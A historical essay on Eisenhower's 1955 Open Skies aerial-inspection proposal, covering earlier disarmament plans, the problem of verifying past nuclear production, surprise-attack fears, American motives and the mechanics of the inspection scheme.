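# Open Skies and the 1955 shift from nuclear disarmament to preventing surprise attack

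## What had the great powers been negotiating before July 1955?

Open Skies was a plan that President Dwight D. Eisenhower of the United States put to the Soviet Union on 21 July 1955, at a summit conference in Geneva. Each country would give the other a full account of its armed forces and military installations, and each would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet leaders turned it down as espionage. In CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American defence research organisation, the plan serves as the example of an attempt at nuclear cooperation that failed. All the same, in the three years after Geneva the two sides spent less time on how to eliminate nuclear weapons and more on inspection, warning and partial steps. Governments now face a comparable choice over artificial intelligence, between limits on how powerful a system may be and arrangements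 under which rivals learn about each other's systems without limiting them. (The Open Skies Treaty, which a larger group of states signed in 1992, is a separate agreement on unarmed observation flights.)

Disarmament is the agreed reduction or elimination of weapons and armed forces. Arms control is broader, meaning any agreed restraint or exchange of information intended to make war less likely or less destructive, whether or not anyone gives up a weapon. A treaty to scrap half of each side's bombers is disarmament, while a promise to announce military exercises in advance is only arms control because it removes no weapons. Open Skies by itself is also only arms control. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, called the two quite different, though they too used "arms control" loosely for both. By 1960 the newer term was familiar enough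 for the American journal *Daedalus* to devote a whole issue to it, *Arms Control* (1960). Diplomats in the early 1950s still talked mostly of disarmament, by which they meant a single programme covering both armies and nuclear weapons.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Anglo-French plan

The talks began in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The General Assembly had set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A Soviet delegate later said, in United Nations records, that its task was to prepare both a prohibition of atomic weapons and a system of international control. None of the negotiators objected to having both, but they disagreed about which should come first.

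Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented the American plan in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. No government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once this system was working, bomb production would stop and the owner of the existing bombs would dispose of them, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of digitised newspapers.

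Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet government submitted a draft convention that reversed his order, so that states would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy their stocks. The draft is the first post-war document in Progress Publishers' *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (1986), an official Soviet collection. The Soviet government made separate proposals on control in June 1947, and in September 1948 it proposed banning atomic weapons and cutting the forces of the five permanent members of the Security Council by a third.

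Each side had picked the order that suited its forces. Under Baruch's sequence, the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the inspectors, who would already be inside the Soviet Union. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would give up its main counterweight to the larger Soviet army before anyone had shown that inspection worked. Cutting every army by a third would not have helped, because the Soviet army would still have been larger. Nine years later, in a February 1955 press report also in Papers Past, American officials were still objecting that destroying all atomic arms would remove the balance against the Soviet mass armies, and that no plan would work without airtight inspection.

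In 1952 the United Nations created a single Disarmament Commission to cover both atomic and conventional weapons. The commission was too large for bargaining, so in April 1954 it formed a Disarmament Subcommittee of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. According to the Eisenhower Library, which keeps the American side's records, all disarmament negotiations from 1955 through 1957 took place in this subcommittee.

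Britain and France gave the Subcommittee a new plan on 11 June 1954, and their way out of the old quarrel was to interleave the steps:

1. States would freeze their armed forces and military spending.
2. They would carry out half of the agreed cuts in troops and conventional weapons, and then stop making nuclear weapons.
3. They would carry out the other half of the cuts, and then give up nuclear weapons altogether and turn the material to peaceful use.

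Inspectors had to be in place before a stage began and had to report that they could police it. Until the last stage was over, a state could still use nuclear weapons to defend itself against aggression.

Karim Azkoul, the Lebanese delegate, explained the reasoning behind such plans in a General Assembly debate in December 1955, summarized in the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955). He said their drafters wanted to make superiority impossible, not to cure mistrust, by putting ceilings on both sides and adding safeguards against cheating, so that governments that distrusted each other could still sign. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the agreement depend entirely on the safeguards.

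### The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

The Soviet government at first refused the Anglo-French plan, but on 30 September 1954 it accepted the plan as a basis for negotiation, dropping its demand for an unconditional nuclear ban at the outset. In February 1955 it went back to demanding the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, and in March it returned to the Anglo-French plan. By then, as Bloomfield and colleagues show, the Soviet and Western texts both included a freeze, cuts in two stages and the use of existing nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The Western powers proposed to stop making nuclear weapons at the end of the first stage, while the Soviet government proposed to stop at the beginning of the second.

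On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation presented a fuller proposal that moved further towards the Western position. It accepted the force ceilings the West had suggested, which were between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The United States then had nearly 3 million people in uniform and the Soviet Union well over 5 million, so equal ceilings would have required the Soviet Union to cut more men. A 1957 American memorandum in the State Department's published papers dates Soviet acceptance of equal levels from this proposal. The delegation also accepted Western terms on the timing of nuclear disarmament and on a single control organ. It added an early ban on nuclear tests, which no great power had proposed before.

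The provisions on control were also new. In the first stage, states would admit observers to ground control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, to give warning if either side began massing troops and weapons for an attack. The inspectors' powers would grow later, as confidence grew. The Soviet government said it did not offer more at once because states that distrusted each other would not open their factories to foreigners, and an agreement that relied on their doing so would create a false sense of security. It also conceded that a state could evade international control and make atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret, as Western delegates had been saying for years.

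That admission was hard to reconcile with the same government's call, elsewhere in the text, for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. Another difficulty was the timetable, which allowed one year for each stage. The proposal would also have closed all foreign bases, hurting NATO far more than the Soviet Union, whose forces could stay near the front without crossing an ocean. Action against violators would rest with the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto it. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955), Anthony Nutting of Britain objected that nobody could tell from a railway station whether a country was reducing its army. Inspectors would need access to barracks, depots and arms factories, which the Soviet proposal did not provide.

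Even so, the American delegate James Wadsworth said on 12 May that he was gratified to see the Soviet Union accept so many Western concepts. Six days later, the Western members suspended the Subcommittee until after the summit, over Soviet opposition. When it met again, the United States put a reservation on its earlier positions. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that the West never found out how far the Soviet government would have gone.

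The sincerity of both sides is open to doubt. Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, told its Central Committee on 12 July that the May proposals let Moscow take the initiative, which could describe a serious offer or a propaganda move. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990), Evangelista used declassified documents to argue that the two governments were close on the main terms by May 1955 but that the United States did not want an agreement then. Evangelista uses game theory to explain why this matters. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each player is tempted to cheat, but both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, so matching concessions can lead to a deal. If one player prefers the arms race to the deal, the other's concessions won't produce one.

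### The bombs that inspectors could not count

The Soviet admission about secret weapons reflected a real technical problem. Inspectors can measure what a reactor or uranium plant makes from the day they arrive, but they have to reconstruct its earlier output from evidence such as power consumption and operating records, which the state under inspection wrote.

Suppose a country has made enough material for 1,000 bombs, and inspectors can estimate its past production only to within 10 per cent. If the country hands over material for 900 bombs and declares that this is everything, the declaration falls within the margin of error. The country could still be hiding material for about 100 bombs, but nobody could prove it, because an honest country with poor records would look the same.

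The gap widens as production continues. The United States had nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 2,400 in 1955, according to figures it later declassified. Ten per cent of the stock therefore grew from less than one bomb to about 240. Baruch's authority might have accounted for nearly everything in its first year, but no authority could have done so by 1955.

The missing bombs also matter more as countries disarm. If both countries have 1,000 bombs, an extra 100 hidden by one of them changes little, but the same 100 could decide a war once its rival has none. The error matters most in the final stage of a comprehensive plan, when states were to give up nuclear weapons altogether.

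Searching for the bombs was no more promising. Percy Spender of Australia told the First Committee in December 1955 that nobody had yet devised an inspection method that would reveal the extent of past production, according to the United Nations record. Four years later a British minister, John Profumo, told the House of Commons that the only instrument for finding a nuclear weapon in a crate was a screwdriver to open the crate, according to Hansard (1959), the record of the British Parliament. The United States had raised the accounting problem in the Subcommittee in March 1955, so by May both sides had conceded it in public. The problem has outlasted the Cold War. A much later study by the US National Academies describes moving some weapons to a secret site and filing a false declaration as the most straightforward way for a state to cheat.

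According to Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990), the negotiators had concentrated on limiting nuclear material, but turned more to armies and conventional weapons when they could not see how to verify such limits. This shift did not reduce the nuclear danger.

### Why surprise attack had become the leading fear

The surprise attack that worried governments in 1955 was a first strike meant to destroy the other side's forces before they could be used. The hydrogen bomb made such a strike easier to imagine. The Soviet Union announced a hydrogen bomb test in August 1953, and the United States tested a device of about 15 megatons in March 1954. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of explosive power. A 20-megaton bomb has about a thousand times the power of the one that destroyed Nagasaki, so its radius of destruction is about ten times as large and the area about a hundred times. An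 attacker who would once have needed a fleet of aircraft to destroy a large city now needed only one to get through.

The Soviet air force flew a new long-range jet bomber over Moscow on May Day 1954, and American intelligence did not know how many the Soviets had or how fast they were building more. American bombers were concentrated at a few bases, so an enemy who destroyed them on the ground could hope to escape retaliation. The Soviet and American governments also remembered the surprise attacks of 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June and Japan attacked the United States in December.

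In 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of scientists and engineers to study the danger of surprise attack. The group, formally the Technological Capabilities Panel, is usually called the Killian panel after its chairman, James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It delivered its report, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*, in February 1955. The panel judged that the United States had the stronger striking force but was vulnerable to a surprise attack. It expected the American lead to be at its greatest for a few years and then fade, until each country could destroy the other whoever struck first. The panel wanted earlier radar warning, bombers that were harder to catch on the ground, faster work on long-range missiles, and much better intelligence about Soviet forces. To get that intelligence, some of its members had already persuaded Eisenhower in November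 1954 to approve a high-altitude spy plane, the future U-2.

Warning of an attack also looked easier to negotiate than the elimination of bombs. A bomb can be hidden in a crate, but a bomber force needs long runways, fuel stores and hangars, which observers can see from the ground or the air. Inspectors might therefore notice aircraft gathering even if they could not certify that a country had no nuclear weapons left. The Soviet proposal for control posts relied on this reasoning, although the Western governments doubted that observers at fixed points would detect an attack by air.

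### The eve of Geneva

On 10 May, the day the Soviet Union made its disarmament proposal, Britain, France and the United States invited it to a summit. The mood between the two sides was better than it had been for years, although West Germany had just joined NATO over strong Soviet objections. On 15 May the four powers signed a treaty ending their occupation of Austria. The United States still had to decide what to propose at the summit. Harold Stassen, whom Eisenhower had appointed in March to review disarmament policy, was calling for protection against surprise attack, with inspection partly from the air. In June a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia recommended mutual inspection before any limits on arms.

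The conference opened on 18 July 1955 and was the first of its kind since Potsdam ten years earlier. Eisenhower came for the United States, Prime Minister Anthony Eden for Britain, Prime Minister Edgar Faure for France and Premier Nikolai Bulganin for the Soviet Union. Their foreign ministers, John Foster Dulles, Harold Macmillan, Antoine Pinay and Vyacheslav Molotov, also attended, as did Khrushchev, who held no government post equal to Bulganin's but had more power.

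## Where did the aerial-inspection plan come from, and what did its authors want?

The idea of inspecting a country from the air was about ten years old when Eisenhower took it to Geneva. American officials had presented it to the Soviet Union repeatedly since 1945, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), written for supporters of American air power. In the earlier versions, aerial photographs would have helped inspectors check that a country was obeying weapons limits. In 1955 the Americans proposed using them to guard against surprise attack, so the flights could begin before countries had agreed to any limits.

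Richard Leghorn, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who specialised in optics, came to aerial inspection through military reconnaissance. Some accounts credit him with an early version of mutual inspection. In January and February 1952 he belonged to the Beacon Hill study group, fifteen specialists whom the Air Force brought together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to improve its aerial intelligence (Hall, *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, 1992). The group recommended flying cameras near Soviet territory on high-altitude aircraft and balloons. Another member, Polaroid founder Edwin Land, later led the intelligence work of the Killian panel. Both men knew what aerial photographs could show because they had studied how to take them without Soviet consent.

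The version of the aerial-inspection plan that reached the White House came through Max Millikan, an economist at MIT. According to Boulden, Millikan had heard others discuss mutual aerial inspection at an arms control session in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and suggested it to the panel at Quantico in June 1955.

### The Quantico panel

Nelson Rockefeller organised the panel. He was then a special assistant to Eisenhower, and his job included psychological strategy towards the Communist countries. The United States had issued invitations to a summit before deciding what to propose there, and Rockefeller wanted ideas for it. The group was formally called the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel, and it studied the vulnerabilities of the Soviet bloc. Its chairman was Walt Rostow, an economic historian at MIT, who later wrote a history of the episode.

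The panel gave Rockefeller its report on 10 June. Its members believed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in most kinds of military strength but could lose that lead over the next five years. They named German reunification and a serious disarmament agreement as the two main objectives of American policy. They did not think an agreement would be worth having without inspection, so they proposed to find out how much inspection the Soviet government would accept. If it refused, they thought the United States should conclude that the Soviets were not serious about disarmament and start a large programme of military spending to stay ahead.

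The five-year estimate explains the hurry. If the Soviet Union refused in 1955, the United States would still have time to build more weapons while it was ahead, but by 1960, after years of negotiation and the same refusal, that lead might already be gone.

The panel recommended two agreements. Under the first, the two sides would inspect each other's military installations and weapons. The panel wrote that "this agreement would not make provision for arms limitation" until the two sides had learned whether such inspection worked. The inspectors' findings would help the two governments design a control plan later. The second agreement would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes, with control points to register and inspect the aircraft. Eisenhower's offer at Geneva was narrower, covering only flights by the United States and the Soviet Union over each other.

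Leaving out arms limits was a large change from the Baruch Plan and the Anglo-French plan. The panel had a practical reason, since nobody had tried inspection on this scale and the experts could not say what it would reveal. But inspection without arms limits also suited the country that was ahead, because it could learn about its rival's forces without giving up any of its own.

The proposed test of Soviet seriousness had a weakness, because a refusal would reveal little if even a government that wanted a disarmament agreement was likely to refuse inspection. Suppose an American official thinks it equally likely that the Soviet government does or does not want an agreement, and that a government that does not want one will always refuse. If a government that wants one would accept inspection eight times in ten, a refusal lowers the chance that Moscow is serious from 50 per cent to about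 17 per cent. If it would instead refuse eight times in ten, a refusal lowers the chance only to about 44 per cent.

The second case was closer to the facts of 1955. The physicist Edward Teller wrote in *A Proposed "Open Skies" Policy* (1976) that the Soviet Union had then been grossly inferior to the United States and that its leaders did not want this known. A Soviet government could therefore have had good reason to refuse aerial inspection even if it wanted both sides to disarm. The Americans also had the proposal of 10 May as evidence of Soviet intentions. Asking for more control posts, or for mobile ones, would have tested the Soviet position while exposing fewer Soviet secrets than aerial inspection.

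At least one critic inside the American government thought the panel had been too trusting. On 23 June Lieutenant Colonel Philip Corso attacked ten of its ideas in a memorandum, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* (1955). The panel had written that trust was essential to arms control, and Corso replied that nobody could trust Communists. He rejected the suggestions that Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of American strength and that Soviet power might withdraw from Eastern Europe, and he opposed more trade with the Soviet bloc. He did not mention aerial inspection, so the memorandum doesn't show what officials thought of that proposal. It does give some idea of the report as a whole, which combined conciliatory measures such as trade with attempts to strain the alliance between Moscow and Beijing.

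### Rockefeller, Dulles and the decision in Geneva

The report circulated widely in Washington, but the inspection proposal attracted little support at first. In July Rockefeller took it in person to Eisenhower, who was interested. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, was unsure and worried, according to Boulden, that the United States might offer something for the sake of the moment and regret it later.

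Dulles also thought Rockefeller was intruding on his job. On 7 July the National Security Council, the President's main committee on defence and foreign policy, adopted the official position for the summit, and Eisenhower approved it on 11 July, according to the document list in the State Department's *Development of the Final United States Position*. That same day Rockefeller completed a booklet for the President called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles glanced through it and found that many of its proposals contradicted his department's policy. According to his note of their meeting on 12 July, *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Dulles told Rockefeller that some presidents had ignored the State Department and relied on private advisers, and that he would not be Secretary of State on those terms. Rockefeller said he was bewildered about what his job was and offered to give it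 up.

Rockefeller did not give up on the proposal. He used the days before the Geneva summit to win over Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's senior military officer, and Robert Anderson, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. When the leaders met, Rockefeller and some of his staff waited in Paris, close enough to be called if the proposal came up.

Eisenhower prepared the way in his opening speech on 18 July, when he suggested that the powers might begin with dependable ways to "supervise and inspect military establishments", to prevent both sudden attacks and secret violations. This fitted Dulles's modest aim for the conference. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (1955), Dulles had advised two days earlier, at the President's villa, reminding the British and French leaders that the meeting would look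 for "approaches" to difficult problems, not settle matters of substance.

On 20 July Eisenhower's staff called the Paris group to Geneva, and that evening the President met all his advisers to decide whether to make the offer. Dulles was the last of the principal advisers to agree. In Boulden's account, he changed his mind because the proposal had "drama and substance" and carried no risk for the United States. With Radford and Anderson already in favour, the meeting reached a decision quickly.

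This account may make the decision sound too sudden and give Rockefeller too much credit. Boulden relied partly on Rostow, who had chaired Rockefeller's panel. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *President Eisenhower and Harold Stassen*, a caption to an official photograph, credits Stassen with most of the drafting. Dulles wrote on 20 July that the State Department, the Defense Department and Stassen had been considering this kind of inspection for some time. Most likely, Stassen's staff and the Quantico panel had been working on similar ideas, and Rockefeller's contribution was to get one of them to the President in time.

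Dulles wrote this in a secret cable to his deputy in Washington, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955). It is the most revealing document on American motives, because in a few paragraphs he gave several reasons for the plan:

- The President would show how inspection could reduce the fear of surprise attack.
- The offer would be spectacular, and might deprive the Soviet Union of the advantage it got from the slogan "ban the bomb".
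- The military advisers agreed that the United States would learn more from the flights than the Soviet Union would, and Radford was "enthusiastic".

Dulles also wanted the offer to look spontaneous. The Americans would not consult Britain and France beforehand, though Eisenhower might mention the idea to their leaders in the council chamber just before the session. Dulles's deputy could tell two or three trusted members of Congress that it might happen, so that they could express approval afterwards. But nobody in Washington was to suggest that the move "was premeditated and prearranged". Dulles's reasons for the secrecy were the risk of a leak and relations with the British and French. The department replied the next morning that it had spoken to seven congressional leaders and expected no difficulties.

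### The spy plane came first

By then the United States was already building the U-2, a spy plane that members of the Killian panel had urged Eisenhower to approve. He did so on 24 November 1954, eight months before the summit, and gave the project to the Central Intelligence Agency instead of the Air Force, according to Hall. The aircraft first flew in early August 1955, about two weeks after the leaders left Geneva.

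Popular accounts often reverse this order. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War*, for example, places Eisenhower's idea for Open Skies before the development of the U-2. This mistake makes it seem that Eisenhower turned to espionage only after the Soviets refused him permission for overflights. Their refusal may have influenced his later decisions about when to use the plane, but he had already ordered it.

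The correct date does not prove that the offer was a sham either. In July 1955 nobody had flown a U-2, and its designers could not be sure that it would work or that Soviet fighters would be unable to reach it. Legal flights over the whole Soviet Union, with a list of installations to check them against, would have been far more useful to the Americans than occasional secret ones. The U-2 did make a Soviet refusal less harmful to the United States, which would lose the better source of photographs but might still have another.

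Eisenhower told very few people about the U-2 aircraft. The Killian panel mentioned it only in a classified annex to its report, and the National Security Council did not discuss the programme until 1960. The Council's records from 1955 cannot show how far the U-2 affected his thinking about Open Skies, because most people at the meetings did not know it existed and he would not have raised it in front of them.

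### Sincerity, propaganda and advantage

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records a private discussion of the plan between Eisenhower and his advisers a week after his speech in Geneva. The minutes were top secret, which makes them better evidence than a speech. But Dulles and the others were discussing the President's own proposal in front of him, so they had reason to be polite about it.

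The minutes give the most support to the view that the plan was a sincere first step. Eisenhower said its purpose was to end the possibility of massive surprise attack. He expected inspection to ease tensions and so make arms reductions easier. He told the Council that he had offered to accept the Soviet control posts if the Soviet Union accepted his plan, and that the United States should keep pressing for the plan even if this meant adopting some Soviet ideas on inspection. Dulles argued that no government would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping retaliation, and that the plan would remove that certainty by making surprise impossible.

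They also dealt with practical objections, which they would hardly have needed to do if they were sure the plan would never operate. William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, had imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft on "peaceful" flights over the United States all dropping nuclear bombs at once. Dulles answered that the number of aircraft could be quite small. Stassen reported that his staff was already working out the details, and he and Eisenhower agreed that the two countries would not exchange nuclear weapon designs.

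But Stassen's staff was still working out those details a week after the President made the offer. A government that put successful negotiation first would normally have settled them earlier and consulted its allies. The minutes are also weaker evidence of a wish to disarm than of a wish to prevent surprise attack. In the same meeting, Dulles said that his delegation had kept any reference to banning the bomb out of the summit's final instructions to the foreign ministers. Britain and France had felt unable to oppose such a reference, so the United States might have had to oppose it alone in public. Dulles was relieved that the United States now had time to prepare public opinion, so that nobody could use its opposition to a ban to portray it as an enemy of disarmament.

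That worry about public opinion supports a second view of the plan, that it was propaganda. Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty*, an article by political scientists, says the Soviet rejection was expected and notes that it strengthened American claims that Moscow was insincere about disarmament. According to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, a popular account from the History Channel, Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would never accept. In his memoirs, however, he wrote that for a time he thought Soviet resistance to useful inspection might be weakening. He made both statements after the refusal, when he had reasons to appear shrewd in one and hopeful in the other, so neither settles what he expected in July 1955.

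The offer succeeded as publicity. According to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty*, it brought Eisenhower some of the highest approval ratings of his presidency, and Lyndon Johnson, the leader of the opposing party in the Senate, said it would "separate the warmongers from the peacemakers". The publisher of Rostow's history, *Open Skies* (1982), calls it a stunning but "transient" psychological and political victory. Dulles told the Council that the summit had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. Yet he also urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a "propaganda stunt" and to avoid criticising Moscow for about a month if it did not accept. Even a month's restraint would have missed the best moment to exploit a refusal, which suggests that this was not the only aim.

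Publicity could also have been a way of getting the Soviet Union to agree. In 1953 Eisenhower had proposed an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful uses, and Moscow at first denounced it. The idea became popular abroad, and after nearly three years of American campaigning the Soviet government agreed. Air & Space Forces Magazine described Open Skies as a second attempt to use world opinion to press Moscow into accepting a proposal. On this account, the Americans made the announcement dramatic because they wanted an audience, which does not mean they wanted Moscow to refuse.

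The third view is that the United States wanted intelligence, or a lasting advantage over its rival. Dulles's cable leaves little doubt that it wanted intelligence. The exchange was formally equal, but the Soviet Union had much less to learn from it. The magazine estimated that anyone could photograph 99 per cent of the United States from a hired private aircraft, and assumed that Soviet agents had already done so, while American pilots could not fly far past the Soviet border without being shot down. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *Appendix Seven*, an online supplement to his history of the Cold War, calls the plan "admittedly very one-sided". He argues that Eisenhower's government generally understood that Moscow would reject any agreement that left the Soviet Union permanently inferior, and had little interest in offering terms Moscow might accept.

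Marquardt, in *Transparency and American Primacy in World Politics*, argues more broadly that American governments have long used demands for military openness to discipline their rivals and preserve their own dominance. Part of the Quantico report fits this argument well. The panel worried about losing the American lead and proposed an agreement that would leave American forces untouched. But inspection alone would not have preserved the lead, because it would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building bombers and missiles. The panel expected to keep the lead through higher military spending, which it recommended only if Moscow refused. It also named a serious disarmament agreement as one of its two main goals. Marquardt's argument therefore explains why the plan appealed to Americans better than it explains what they meant to do if the Soviet Union accepted.

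The wish for intelligence is harder to separate from the wish for security. A government that fears a surprise attack needs to know where the other side's bombers are and whether they are preparing to leave, and its intelligence officers want the same information. The United States knew less about Soviet forces than the Soviet Union knew about American ones, so the flights would have given it more new information and perhaps more reassurance. The same photographs could guide an attack, but none of the American documents from June and July 1955 gives that as a purpose.

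The three motives conflict only in their extreme forms. Soviet acceptance would make the United States safer from surprise attack and let it learn more than it gave away. If the Soviet Union refused, the United States would look more peaceful than its rival and could more easily justify building more weapons. Dulles could therefore support the plan without deciding which answer he expected, and his belief that it carried no risk suggests that he did. Radford was most interested in the information. Eisenhower spoke more about the danger of surprise attack than about publicity or intelligence, and the minutes of 28 July suggest that he would have gone ahead if Moscow had agreed.

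## What did Eisenhower offer at Geneva, and how would it have worked?

Eisenhower raised the subject of inspection on 18 July, the first day of the conference, and made his offer three days later. In his *Opening Statement at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he listed the subjects he wanted to discuss: German unification, Eastern Europe, contacts between East and West, international communism and, last, the "overriding problem of armament". He said that governments would like to spend less on weapons but did not dare to, because they feared attack. He therefore suggested inspection "as a first step", before arms cuts, and called it "the foundation for real disarmament".

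On the afternoon of 21 July Bulganin took the chair and presented the Soviet disarmament proposals again, adding that the four powers could promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower replied, in his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), that American scientists knew of no way to be certain that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, and no accounting method that would reveal its true military spending. He said many earlier proposals were "more sweeping than can be insured by effective inspection".

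He then turned to the Soviet delegates and proposed two steps that would begin at once. Each country would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would also provide facilities for the other to photograph its territory from the air, and the visitors could take as many pictures as they liked and study them at home. Eisenhower called this "but a beginning". He wanted the Disarmament Subcommittee to give priority to inspection and to test methods step by step. The United States would reduce its arms "when that system is proved", and only as far as the system could assure results. He did not say who would decide whether the system had been proved.

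The lights went out as Eisenhower finished, and he joked that he had not expected to cause that. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, Faure and Eden both welcomed the offer. Faure also wanted governments to publish their force levels and military budgets, and Eden proposed joint inspection of the forces on either side of the line dividing Europe. The leaders passed all the proposals to their foreign ministers.

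### The outline plan of 30 August

Eisenhower had described the scheme in a few sentences, and his military advisers had to work out what he meant. According to an official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit 1998), Defense Secretary Charles Wilson first asked the Joint Chiefs for a practical outline on 29 July, eight days after the speech. He told them to keep in mind both protecting the United States from surprise attack and the chance of obtaining other valuable intelligence. On 10 August he also asked them to define "complete blueprint". They finished on 19 August, and the United States gave the Subcommittee a slightly altered version on 30 August.

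The blueprints would be lists rather than engineering drawings. As Boulden summarises the plan, each government would list its major land, sea and air forces, including reserves and paramilitary units, with their strength, equipment, commanders and positions. It would also list every military plant and installation, with its location.

The two governments would exchange these lists in stages, starting with the less sensitive material, and each would hand over the same kind of information at the same time. A government that received nothing in return would therefore have given away only one instalment. Inspectors could make spot checks as soon as they had a list, and the Joint Chiefs wanted them to finish checking each stage before the next one began.

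Observers on the ground would do part of the checking. Some would live with military units, and others would staff the ground control posts that the Soviet Union had proposed on 10 May. The Americans added flights, which could cover the territory between the posts.

Each country would fly its own aircraft and use its own cameras. It could make as many flights as it wished, but every aircraft would carry a representative of the country it was flying over. The host would provide bases for the visitors, who would enter and leave through designated points. The two governments would still have to negotiate where those points would be, how officials would clear aircraft and crews, and who would control the air traffic.

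A State Department brochure, *Mutual inspection for peace, gateway to disarmament* (1955), presented the plan to the public. In the plan's last stage, evaluation, specialists would study the photographs and ground reports for signs of an attack. The United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955) shows that France and Britain submitted papers on an international control organ at the same round of meetings. The American plan needed no such body, because each country would inspect the other and draw its own conclusions.

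### How many inspectors?

The August paper contained no numbers. In *Letter From the Secretary of Defense (Wilson)*, Wilson promised Stassen the detailed military studies by 15 October, and the Joint Chiefs delivered theirs four days late.

Inspection would begin with a trial. Each country would name one long-range bomber base, one air base for supporting ground troops, one submarine base, one naval base, one army division and one army supply base. Inspectors would visit these places and aircraft would photograph them, and the trial would also test whether their reports reached headquarters. If the trial worked, inspection would spread to all combat units, then to installations, and finally to the sites where each country stored nuclear weapons. A later, more thorough stage would cover military research centres, again from the outside, and chemical and biological weapons.

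The Joint Chiefs estimated that they would need 35,738 people on the ground, four Air Force wings and four Navy squadrons for that later step. Stassen's own plan of 1 November was similarly ambitious, requiring 20,000 to 30,000 inspectors, 280 posts inside the Soviet Union, and $600 million to $700 million a year.

These figures shocked the people who had been promoting the offer. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative at the United Nations, had been telling other delegates that public opinion would make Moscow accept the offer. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, he told Stassen that 20,000 to 30,000 ground observers was far more than he had expected. In December Stassen himself turned against the idea, because so many Americans in the Soviet Union would be virtual hostages. Eisenhower doubted that the United States could seriously propose so many.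 At Geneva he had told Khrushchev that the Soviet control posts were impractical for the same reason, according to the State Department minutes of 28 July. The Joint Chiefs cut their estimate by 36 per cent, and in January 1956 they told their staff to plan for the first step alone, with no more than 1,000 inspectors.

A thousand inspectors could still check a sample of bases, but they could not watch every airfield, port and railway junction in the Soviet Union's 8.5 million square miles. The plan therefore depended more on aerial photography as the number of inspectors on the ground shrank.

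### What the offer left out

The blueprints would not include nuclear weapon designs. The October plan protected nuclear secrets further by letting inspectors see storage sites only from the outside, so they could not count the bombs inside.

The offer also covered only American and Soviet territory. This was a large gap, because American B-47 bombers depended on bases abroad to refuel on the way to Soviet targets, and Soviet planes over Nebraska or Texas could not have photographed preparations in Morocco. In October the United States proposed extending the plan to other countries, including those with American bases, though its brochure had shown this as a later stage, after the system was running in the first two countries.

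The plan also would not have reduced any weapons. Both countries could have kept building bombers and hydrogen bombs while they photographed each other, and this became one of the main Soviet objections.

### What a camera could see

In March 1958 Whitmore, the chief topographic engineer of the US Geological Survey, worked out the coverage in *The Role of Photogrammetry in an "Open Skies" Program* for an audience of specialists in measuring from photographs. He considered only equipment that already existed.

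An aircraft nine miles up with a standard six-inch mapping camera could photograph a strip 13.5 miles wide. The negative was nine inches across, one and a half times the camera's focal length, so the strip was one and a half times as wide as the aircraft was high. A jet flying at 750 miles an hour could cover about 65,000 square miles in a day of good weather, or about 50,000 after allowing for overlap between strips. At that rate, ten aircraft could photograph the whole Soviet Union in 17 clear days. The slower aircraft of 1955 would have needed longer.

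These photographs would have a scale of 1:94,000. Whitmore thought they would show roads, railways, airfields and construction work, but not the details of a military installation. Inspectors would need scales of about 1:5,000 or 1:10,000 to see those details, which they could get by flying lower or using a longer lens. The table roughly compares the scales. It assumes that lens and film can separate 20 pairs of lines per millimetre, a plausible figure for mapping cameras of the time, and that the aircraft keeps the same camera and speed but flies lower for the larger scales.

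| Scale | 50-metre bomber on the negative | 8-metre fuel truck on the negative | Finest detail on the ground | Aircraft-days to cover the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:94,000 | 0.5 mm | 0.09 mm | about 5 m | 170 |
| 1:10,000 | 5 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.5 m | about 1,600 |
| 1:5,000 | 10 mm | 1.6 mm | 0.25 m | about 3,200 |

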